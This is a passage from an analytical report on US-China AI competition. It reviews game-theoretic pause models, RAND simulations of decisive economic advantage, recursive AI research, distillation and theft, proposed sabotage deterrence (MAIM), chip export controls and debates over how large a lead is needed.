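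| 73% | Cost below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Cost below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A large lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but harder for the laggard. If its rival has paused, a country that is far behind can roughly triple its chance of winning by racing, from 12 to 38 percent. A country that is level with its rival can raise its chance from 50 to 82 percent, a smaller proportional gain. The laggard must therefore fear catastrophe more than an evenly matched country would before it will pause.

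Giving the laggard more chips can lead to either more racing or less. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. When the frontrunner's chance of winning is 88 percent, it pauses and the laggard races. If the laggard gains enough compute to cut that chance to 73 percent, both race. If the laggard catches up completely, both could pause, provided they trust each other.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly worry about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as a victory would be good. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence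 in 2025.

In the researchers' model, each country chooses only once whether to race or pause. A country that pauses can't restart when it discovers that the other is racing, so response time has no effect. The researchers name this as a limitation and suggest a version with several moves. That version could make pausing more attractive, since pausing would no longer leave a country defenceless for the rest of the race.

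### Whether compute or response time changes the outcome

Most of these models can't compare compute with response time, because they contain only one of the two or neither:

| Model | Difference in compute or capability | Response during the race |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | A firm may be ahead, but both have the same top speed | Yes, at once or after a fixed delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 | Both advance at the same speed until one stops | Yes, at once or after a random delay |
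| Abraham and colleagues, single choice | None | No |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated choice | None | Yes, from the next round |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, with compute as one part of the lead | No |
| Gan | The follower is behind and has less compute | Yes, if inspectors find the breach in time |

In Fudenberg and Koh's games, a faster response can turn a race into mutual restraint, but the games don't show what extra chips would do. The moratorium model shows the effect of extra chips but not of a faster response. Only Gan varies both within one game, and his results allow a rough comparison. Each row in the next table changes one feature of the main case.

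| Change to the main case | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has 7% of the leader's research compute instead of 1.7%, and copies less | 8.0 |
| Follower has 18%, and copies less | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much as the leader, and copies nothing | Never |
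| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Both countries also do the same safety research | 25.5 |

A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement as much as doubling the speed at which both countries' compute grows does. Governments may find the delay easier to prevent. A leader could keep a research team and some chips ready to resume work, whereas slowing compute growth would mean limiting chip production or construction in both countries.

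The agreement lasts even less time when the follower has more compute. By most estimates of compute, the rows with 7 and 18 percent are closest to the actual gap between the United States and China. With Gan's payoffs, an agreement between them would last between two and a half and eight months, rather than nineteen. These rows also assume that the follower copies less, which slows it down. If the follower gained the chips and kept copying as before, the leader would have even less time.

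Cheaper inspections can offset much of this. Halving their cost shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 3.45 months. An agreement could then begin even if the follower has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind, because it would need 4.4 months to catch up, which is longer than the window.

The length of the agreement also depends on how long a lead must be to decide the race. Suppose two countries start the pause with equal capabilities and compute, and the first to gain a certain lead wins. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible at the normal inspection cost. If winning takes a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes an 18-month lead, until month 22.8. Raising the decisive lead from 12 months to 18 moves the end of the agreement by more than ten months, whereas a two-month delay in restarting moves it by eight.

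Gan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether rivals with similar compute find it easier to hold back. In Gan's game, a closer follower always makes an agreement harder, because it leaves less time to catch a cheater. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, catching up can make a mutual pause possible, because a country with good odds has less to gain from a desperate gamble. Countries in that model never have to catch a cheater, so Gan's result is more relevant to an agreement that depends on inspections.

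In these games, a government cannot respond to its rival's move by pooling its chips. Countries in Gan's model install compute at a fixed rate whatever happens, and firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't exceed a common top speed. A government that could quickly take over its companies' chips would catch up faster than its official research programme suggested, and inspectors who watched only that programme would overestimate how long they had.

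## When a lead can no longer be answered by catching up

How long Gan's agreement lasts depends heavily on whether a lead of six, 12 or 18 months is enough to win, and these figures are assumptions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme lead a decisive strategic advantage. As Mateusz quotes him, a country with this advantage has enough technology and other resources "to achieve complete world domination".

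*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), describes a slower way for a follower to lose. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

A strategic advantage depends on what a country can do to its rivals, while an economic one depends on whether its lead is growing. A country with a fifth more income than its rival could have a decisive economic advantage if the gap kept growing, but a country with five times its rival's income would not have one if the gap were closing. Sytsma thinks a strategic advantage can produce an economic one, but that an economic one can also grow out of a modest lead. He leaves open whether a country could turn an economic advantage into military power.

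### How a gap can feed itself

Sytsma's model compares a leading economy with a follower using four gaps. The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and electricity that limit deployment, and the capital gap covers all other machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

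Diffusion closes a share *p* of the technology gap each year, much as in Gan's model. But developers learn from seeing their AI at work, so a leader that deploys more AI also improves it faster. Better AI is in turn worth deploying more widely. The deployment gap tends to close by a share *q* each year as the follower imitates the leader. With plentiful hardware, this gives:

*Yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − p × technology gap*

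*Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − q × deployment gap*

*β* is the effect of deployment on technology, and *ρ* is the effect of technology on deployment. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are the same size and imitation closes 20 percent of each every year. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, each gap loses 20 percent and regains 10, so it shrinks by 10 percent a year. If both are 0.3, each gap grows by 10 percent a year. In general, the gaps grow if *βρ* is larger than *pq*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of the two gaps that imitation closes each year. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so a small lead can grow and a large one can disappear.

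Scarce hardware interrupts this feedback, because the leader can't run more AI than its chips allow. But a richer country can also afford more chips. Let *μ* be the effect of the income gap on hardware investment, and *r* the share of the hardware gap that would otherwise close each year. If investors respond quickly, the gaps now grow when:

*βμ > p(r − μ)*

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three gaps close by 15 percent a year, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gaps would grow because *βρ*, at 0.08, exceeds *pq*, at 0.0225. With scarce hardware, they would shrink because *βμ* is 0.01, less than the 0.015 on the other side of the condition. But if the leader reinvested more of its income, the shortage would protect its lead, since the follower could not afford to build the hardware it needed.

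Slow investment in other capital mostly delays the income gap. If hardware is plentiful and investors take years to respond to higher productivity, the technology and deployment gaps grow as they would have otherwise.

The model also allows *p* to be negative. In that case, better AI speeds up AI research by more than diffusion helps the follower, and the technology gap grows even if neither country deploys its AI widely. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

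### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 simulated competitions, each lasting 20 years. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Investment is fast in half the runs and slow in the other half.

Sytsma counts a run as showing a decisive economic advantage if the gap would keep growing without intervention. He separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. At that ratio, a leader spending 10 percent of its income on AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output. The first two counts below are calculated from the shares in the study.

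| Result after 20 years | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gap tends to close | 844 | 21% |
| Gap tends to grow but stays below 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
| 100-fold gap, with self-reinforcing AI research | 1,942 | 49% |
| 100-fold gap, through reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 2% |
| 100-fold gap, through deployment and learning alone | 2 | Under 0.1% |

Almost four-fifths of the runs therefore count as decisive economic advantages, but the label covers very different outcomes. In the second row, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only 30 percent higher than the follower's, which few governments would call dominance.

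The shares depend on the ranges used in the simulations, so they aren't forecasts either. The range for the technology gap's own growth rate runs from −30 to +50 percent a year. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 runs would have had self-reinforcing research from the start, and almost four-fifths of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only about one in 18 reached a 100-fold gap. If self-reinforcing research is unlikely, the same simulations imply that extreme dominance is unlikely too.

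The upper end of that range depends on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves as much every six months as it would if compute doubled. He assumes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter for the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed despite copying. Together, these give about 53 percent a year, which he rounds down to 50. If the leader kept only a tenth of the extra speed, the result would be 21 percent.

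A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap rises from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after 24 months. But the share that converges stays near 20 percent, because the length of the head start doesn't change whether a gap is self-reinforcing.

### What happens when the follower intervenes

Sytsma then reran the competitions that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene as soon as the leader had five times its income. He tested two packages of measures:

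- Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and supply chains, which slows both its research and its growth in hardware.
- Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and procurement rules, so that the leader earns and learns less from it.

The table shows how often each package kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20, and the average delay when it didn't.

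| Package | Strength | Avoided, self-reinforcing research | Delay | Avoided, other causes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
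| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial works well against a lead that comes from reinvestment, because it can turn a growing gap into a shrinking one. With scarce hardware, fast investment and one set of values from Sytsma's ranges (*β* of 0.5, *μ* of 0.08, *p* of 10 percent and *r* of 20 percent), the gap grows by about 9 percent a year. Strong denial would make it shrink by almost 3 percent a year. The percentages for "other causes" come from only about 80 runs, so they are much less certain than those for self-reinforcing research.

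Self-reinforcing research is harder to stop because the packages mostly act on hardware and deployment, while the technology gap grows by itself. Strong denial lowers the gap's own growth rate, which can be as high as 50 percent, by only 6 percentage points. The poor results therefore partly reflect how small Sytsma made the measures. A follower that could cut the rate by 20 or 30 points would do much better, but he doesn't test that case.

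Starting earlier helps because a measure that slows growth then has longer to work. Suppose the logarithm of the income gap grows by 30 percent a year, and a measure reduces this to 24 percent. If the follower acts when the leader has five times its income, the gap reaches 100-fold after 4.4 years instead of 3.5. If it acts when the leader is only 50 percent richer, that takes 10.1 years instead of 8.1, so the measure gains two years rather than less than one. These growth rates are invented, but the pattern matches Sytsma's results. Strong denial avoids about 25 percent of the 100-fold gaps from self-reinforcing research if it starts early, compared with 11.5 percent if it starts at a fivefold gap.

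Sytsma concludes from this that the timing of denial may matter more than its strength, but his numbers support that only in some cases. When a lead comes from reinvestment, strong denial works almost as well late as early, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

### What limits the RAND result

The model assumes that AI can do every job a human can, and that its owners can deploy it reliably and keep it under control. Sytsma shows in an appendix that dominance remains possible when AI replaces people less perfectly, although it would probably develop at a different speed. The model does not include accidents with uncontrolled AI, which could end the competition.

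Constant rates probably exaggerate the largest gaps. If a follower copied faster as it fell further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow forever would level off, though perhaps at a very high ratio. The model also omits trade in AI services, alliances and political reactions, and a country facing a rival with five times its income would surely look for allies. Sytsma had no past data for the two effects that link deployment and technology, so he tested the full range from zero to one.

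The model's main limitation for the dispute about pooling is that it treats hardware as belonging to a whole economy and doesn't let governments move their chips into one project. The simulations therefore can't show whether a large pool would rescue a follower. They do show why total compute may matter after a rival has matched the leader's best AI model, since income from deployment pays for the next generation of hardware.

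### When AI does the research

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done entirely by AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, argues that recursion could turn a national lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority. It notes that AI companies expect something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a temporary lead could become durable because AI can help make smarter AI.

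Compute matters here because AI researchers run on chips. Suppose recursion makes the leader's research ten times as fast, and the follower reaches the same stage six months later. By then the leader has made five years of progress at the old speed. If the follower also becomes ten times as fast, it stays six months behind. But if it has only a sixteenth of the leader's compute, Gan's square-root rule gives it a quarter of the leader's speed. Without copying, it needs 24 months to do what the leader did in six, so its lag grows to two years. The speeds are invented, but the example shows how a fixed compute advantage could produce a growing lead.

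As of 2026, the evidence on such feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, is mixed. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, concludes from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough compute and data. Much of AI research has measurable goals, such as a faster training run or a better test score, so it may be easier to automate than most science. But OpenAI has an interest in the success of AI, and success is harder to measure when choosing which question to study.

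Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and note that each equal improvement in a model has so far taken a larger increase in compute than the one before. Hardware, industrial capacity and electricity could also become bottlenecks. If progress slowed for these reasons, a follower would catch up soon after its own AI began to improve itself. This is a prediction about what is likely, not a measured result. Even a brief burst of very fast progress might do harm.

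The lag between Chinese and American models is more direct evidence on whether the technology gap is self-reinforcing. For that to happen, AI's contribution to AI research has to help the leader more than diffusion helps the follower. The lag showed no clear upward trend between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, although AI became useful for programming during that time, so copying has roughly kept pace so far. This doesn't show what would happen if AI research were fully automated.

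### Leaks

Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors too. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but the model still showed other developers where to put their effort. Anthropic says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

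Most of these leaks began with a publication or a product. If a developer kept its best models to itself during recursive self-improvement, rivals could still steal the models or the methods behind them. Arbel and Tokson consider the networked data centres of private companies easier targets than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets.

They also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines. Both depend on factories and on skills learned on the job, which spies can't easily copy. This makes a lasting lead more plausible in chips than in models. In Sytsma's simulations, reinvestment in hardware protects this kind of lead.

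### Whether a lead gives usable power

A country can be far stronger than another and still be unable to control it. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have Stone Age tools and have driven off outsiders. The island is a weak comparison, since no industrial country has much to gain by conquering it. The wars are better evidence that a lead in weapons and wealth doesn't guarantee political control without unacceptable losses.

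China has nuclear weapons, which none of those opponents had. Arbel and Tokson note that many of its nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so even very advanced AI couldn't easily disable them by hacking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI scientists might invent weapons or missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence.

Pruet and colleagues give an example of how that could happen. If AI sped up progress in detecting submarines tenfold from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of advances by 2040. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. But a country would also have to build the new sensors and place them in the oceans, which would take time even with AI's help.

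Armed forces may also be slow to adopt AI. Several security experts told Pruet and colleagues that military adoption would matter more than the technology itself. America's AI chips can already generate several times as much text in a day as in all the books ever published, yet in February 2026 the OpenAI paper found that output on this scale had not changed the foundations of national power. It leaves open whether compute will become decisive for that power.

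A six-month lead may matter little if the leader needs three years to turn it into weapons, factories or a stronger army. The danger is greater in fields where software is enough, such as hacking, because the leader can use a new model almost immediately.

### Sabotage as a response

A follower that can't catch up in time can try to delay the leader. Suppose the follower needs nine months to build an equal model, but the leader will have a usable advantage in six. If sabotage sets the leader back by four months, the follower has ten months and can finish in time. The sabotage doesn't need much compute, but the follower has to notice the danger early and have the means ready.

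Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, no country would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim would strike back. Here, the rivals would strike before being attacked.

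As Hendrycks and Khoja explain the proposal, governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, above all a fully automated recursion. They would interfere with such a project in limited ways at first and escalate only if it continued. Spies and inspectors would help them tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. The aim is to gain some years to agree on more reliable verification.

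Concentrating compute at a single huge site makes a project more vulnerable to attack. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. A project that loses one of ten equal sites keeps 90 percent of its compute and, by the square-root rule, about 95 percent of its research speed, while a project that loses its only site can't continue its research. Spreading out helps less if every site must wait for all the others, as in conventional training, and it doesn't protect against attacks on shared software or the supply of new chips.

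Pooling chips in one place could help a follower reach the frontier, but it could also make the follower easier for the leader to stop. The leader faces the same risk if it relies on a single giant campus.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja relay an objection from researchers at RAND, who doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its AI project if it gives in and loses it to sabotage if it refuses, so it might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country which refuses must also spend money and time protecting its data centres, which slows its research. That makes the threat useful for delaying a determined rival, though this falls short of deterring it.

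*Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, questions whether governments could define and monitor the forbidden activities, and whether sabotage could prevent progress. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the scheme would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney argue that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence and that victims might not know who had attacked them. The reply is that effective sabotage doesn't require retaliation or a known attacker. Even so, the victim might blame the wrong country and strike back.

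The scheme could also fail if a recursion moves too fast. David Abecassis argues that one might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. A government with months to respond would need prepared plans and a quick decision, but one with only days would have to act before the recursion began, when it would have much weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

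AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that governments could judge a rival's progress even with more time. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A government might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In one example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. China's integrated computing network, which the government says is for businesses and public services, could easily cause that mistake.

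## What the strategic analyses recommend and on what assumptions

Most strategic analyses recommend milder measures than sabotage, such as limits on chip sales, protection against copying, faster adoption or slower development. They differ mainly on what decides the competition and when AI will become powerful enough to reshape economies and the balance of power.

Four of the analyses favor keeping or extending the American lead in AI. In the CSIS paper, Harithas supports chip controls as a way to keep raising the amount of compute a country needs to compete. The AI Futures Project argues in *Why America Wins* that better enforcement of those controls could decide who leads. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI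 R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress make 23 recommendations, seven of which would extend the American lead.

Three others doubt that being first matters so much. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, takes from earlier authors a list of five races between countries: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to apply it in their armed forces and intelligence services, and to avoid a disaster caused by neglecting safety. Arbel and Tokson deny that the competition has a finish line. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, asks whether racing is in the racers' own interest.

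Most entries in the table's last column are inferences from the arguments, since few authors name a finding that would change their minds.

| Analysis | What decides the competition | When transformative AI arrives | Main recommendation | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Whether one Chinese developer can get enough chips | No date, but one model may need millions of chips by 2030 | Keep raising the compute needed to compete | A method that needs far fewer chips |
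| Anthropic | Compute, and through it the best model | By 2028 | Close gaps in chip controls, stop distillation, export American AI | China keeps up without American chips or models |
| Fist and colleagues | A compute lead that buys time to manage risks | Uncertain; companies forecast fully automated AI research by 2028 | Extend the lead, protect models, monitor foreign compute, talk to China | More compute adds little time |
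| AI Futures Project | Compute in the largest single project | 2027 to 2028 | Enforce chip controls or negotiate a treaty | Arrival in the 2030s |
| Jackson | Benefits of AI minus the damage it does, over many years | No date | Build resilience to AI accidents | A permanent advantage for whoever is first |
| Arbel and Tokson | Nothing decides it for good | No date | Weigh costs and benefits of AI rules as for other technologies | Self-improvement with exponential returns |
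| Grace | Whether speed serves the developer's own interest | No date | Don't assume that rivals can't agree to slow down | Proof that the first to build advanced AI could control it |

### An early or a late arrival

The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development in 2027 and 2028, when China will still depend partly on smuggled chips. It thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips at home by the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls as loosely as in 2025. Strict enforcement that also covers chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. The group concedes that China would be in a strong position if the speed-up came only in the 2030s.

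China's advantage in electricity also matters more if AI arrives late, because by then it may have enough chips to use the power. According to Fist and colleagues, China generated about as much electricity as the United States in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2025.

Without better enforcement, the AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If the decisive years begin in 2030, the latest of its members' median forecasts, the United States would enter them with hardly any lead, so even a small error in the date would matter. So far, though, the measured lag hasn't been shrinking.

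The date also determines which controls are useful. A ban on selling or renting out chips can reduce a rival's supply within months, but a ban on new chipmaking machines takes years to have much effect because it limits factories that the rival has yet to build. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 but wants both kinds of control. If it is right, equipment controls will have had little time to work by then, though limits on servicing machines already in China could reduce output sooner.

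Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, describes a Chinese strategy of catching up in chips over about ten years. In the meantime, China would accept models that are one or two years behind and use them more widely than Americans use theirs. The post points out that this strategy makes little sense if AI soon becomes superintelligent. Its account of Chinese thinking comes mostly from private conversations, but Chan likewise told the House committee that Beijing aims to spread AI through industry and services rather than build AGI.

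### The best model or the widest use

Anthropic considers model capability the most important front of the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, worldwide sales and political stability. But it warns that China could gain the advantage with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster in its economy and security services. Chan's testimony suggests that China is trying to do this. He cites humanoid robots in car factories and openly published Chinese models, which developers now download from Hugging Face more often than American ones.

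Armed forces can only use models they have tested and installed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (January 2026) therefore treats the time from experiment to trusted use as decisive. It backs a new American military strategy that aims to bring in new commercial models within 30 days and lets a board that meets monthly waive internal rules that cause delays. These measures speed up deployment, the last stage of a response, which extra training compute can't do.

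Moving quickly also carries risks. The institute warns that sharing military data more widely gives spies more to steal. To reduce these risks, it recommends continuing to test systems after release and measuring how quickly the forces can withdraw a faulty update.

Jackson makes a more general case against judging countries by who develops advanced AI first. Advanced AI produces benefits over many years, but accidents, misuse and disruption reduce them. Suppose AI is worth 10 a year to each of two countries. One starts two years earlier but loses 5 a year to accidents, while the other loses only 2. The late starter's total benefits overtake the early starter's a little over five years after the early one began. These numbers are invented, and the result fails if the early starter can use its two-year lead to shut the other out.

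Data can't easily settle whether models or adoption matter more. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have", though he said the United States leads on most measures.

### Chip controls and the size of the pool

Chip controls limit how much compute a rival can pool. In 2025 RAND noted that they affect a single training run less than they affect a whole country's AI industry. A government short of chips can still give the ones it has to one project. If Harithas is right that one project is enough, controls do little against the danger he describes until a single model needs millions of chips. If the competition depends on large-scale use, controls start to help much earlier.

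Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the compute each can use. They attribute the smaller advantage in usable compute to licensed sales, smuggling, rented chips, and foundries such as TSMC, which may be making chips for Chinese front companies in other countries. The November rule, which came after their report, covers part of the rented compute. Fist and colleagues want Congress to write the export limits into law and to require technology that verifies where chips are.

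Better enforcement would be cheap compared with data centres. The AI Futures Project puts the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget at $200 million and cites a CNAS proposal to spend $57 million on improvements.

The gain in time might be smaller than Fist and colleagues hope. In their best case, which also includes measures against distillation, the American lead grows to more than two years. The formula that fits the institute's estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage gives just under 22 months for a 100-fold advantage without distillation. A two-year lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold.

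### Whether chip controls backfire

The most common objection is that controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Chan says China had planned since 2014 to become a leading chipmaker, but only the American restrictions turned the plan into something like a Manhattan Project. Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. He would keep them, but put most of the effort into strengthening American AI.

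Market share is weak evidence for this because the domestic share rises when a foreign supplier has to leave, even if domestic factories make no more than before. Output is a better measure. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's production falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, so Chinese output could fall further behind even while growing quickly.

Anthropic also replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. This shows that China already wanted self-sufficiency, but the controls may still have added to that effort. Astral Codex Ten makes the stronger reply that if Washington sold chips freely, China could use them for AI and still subsidise its own chip industry. One piece of evidence for this is that Beijing steered companies away from Nvidia hardware even when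 Washington had licensed H200 sales.

A ban on chip sales gives Chinese factories more customers, as Chan describes, but equipment controls counter this by limiting how many chips those factories can make. According to Epoch AI, the equipment controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale frontier AI needs. Chan agrees that Chinese factories have to use older machines in repeated passes, which lowers yields and raises costs. Fist and colleagues support the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict one widely used type of these older machines throughout China.

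Selling chips to China to discourage domestic production would greatly reduce the American advantage. Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress projection in which freer exports cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute added in 2026 from between 10 and 30 to about two. If the two countries' total stocks reached those ratios, the American lead without distillation would fall from at least 11 months to about three.

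Even if Chan is right about Chinese chipmaking, the controls may not be a mistake. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, slowing Chinese AI now matters more than faster Chinese chip production in 2033. If it arrives in 2035, the controls may have helped China prepare. An estimate of how many chips China would be making without the controls is missing.

Companies on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia lobbies to sell to China, and its chief executive has claimed that China is "right behind us". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and while chips are scarce, any chip Nvidia can't sell to China is available to other buyers.

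### Limits on copying

Measures against distillation and theft slow diffusion. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distilling a model without permission is illegal. Fist and colleagues want competing American companies to be able to warn each other about distillers without breaking antitrust law.

Distillation is widespread, according to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites the company's finding that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Fist and colleagues say stopping distillation would extend the lead by about seven months, but that figure is an estimate from American industry, which would benefit from a crackdown. Khan, who co-wrote the report, told the newspaper that a gap of three to six months could almost double.

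Anthropic's defences may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. That suggests it takes the threat seriously, although a company might also accept such a loss to weaken its competitors.

Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories could regret cutting off their rivals, because a developer that can no longer copy has more reason to learn to invent. Anthropic argues that inventing takes a lot of compute, but that reply depends on China remaining short of chips. Chip controls also limit what a rival gains from distillation, since they keep its models smaller, and smaller models learn less from a large teacher model.

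Theft could do more damage than distillation, since a rival with a copy of the finished model would catch up at once. The AI Futures Project warns that extreme security would slow American research, because many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without phones. Fist and colleagues propose a highly secure government data centre to which companies could move their most sensitive models. They cite a RAND estimate that a trial version would cost $37 to $50 million. The data centre would protect finished models, but not the methods that researchers know.

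### Preparing one's own response

Monitoring and prepared plans shorten the American response time instead of lengthening China's catch-up time. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material. They also want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would place staff inside the leading AI companies.

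Their report implies a response window of about four months for the United States to protect its software, because in August 2026 they expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. But one programme they recommend, Operation Patchlight, would spend three years finding and repairing flaws in open-source code, and another would rewrite insecure code by 2030. The first repairs could help within months, but most of the work would come too late for that window. It could still protect against later, more capable models, since they estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months.

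Repairing software is useful even if monitoring misses a rival's advance, because the repairs help defend against attacks regardless of who the attacker is or which model it uses. The Institute for Progress has a stake in both programmes because it published the proposals for them.

### How large a lead is enough

Many people in Washington want a larger lead so that the United States has room to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked some of them how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, any lead can seem too small. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

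The current lag of Chinese models behind American ones may be the wrong figure for a government considering a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They distinguish what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, a contribution that would shrink if American progress slowed.

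In one of ChinaTalk's examples, China gains six months by following American developers closely, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then have six months' less material to learn from, so the balance may hardly change. The example assumes that they can't steal the unreleased models.

Ordinary safety rules would lose far less time than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the bills under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. If that cut a tenfold American advantage to 9.8-fold, the loss under the formula would be about three days.

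Arbel and Tokson, who criticize the race idea, think the search for a safe lead starts from a mistake. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival, since otherwise the competition continues. They also fear that talk of a race helps to create one, because each country treats the other's spending as a threat and spends more itself. They still think an American lead is worth having, but they want it to rest on reliable and safe AI, under rules that weigh costs and benefits as the rules for medicines and cars do.

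Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what would be good for them. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city that waits may lose the treasure to a rival. But the rival's hurry is not evidence of what is inside, and a rival that understood the danger might agree to wait too.

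### What Chinese researchers expect

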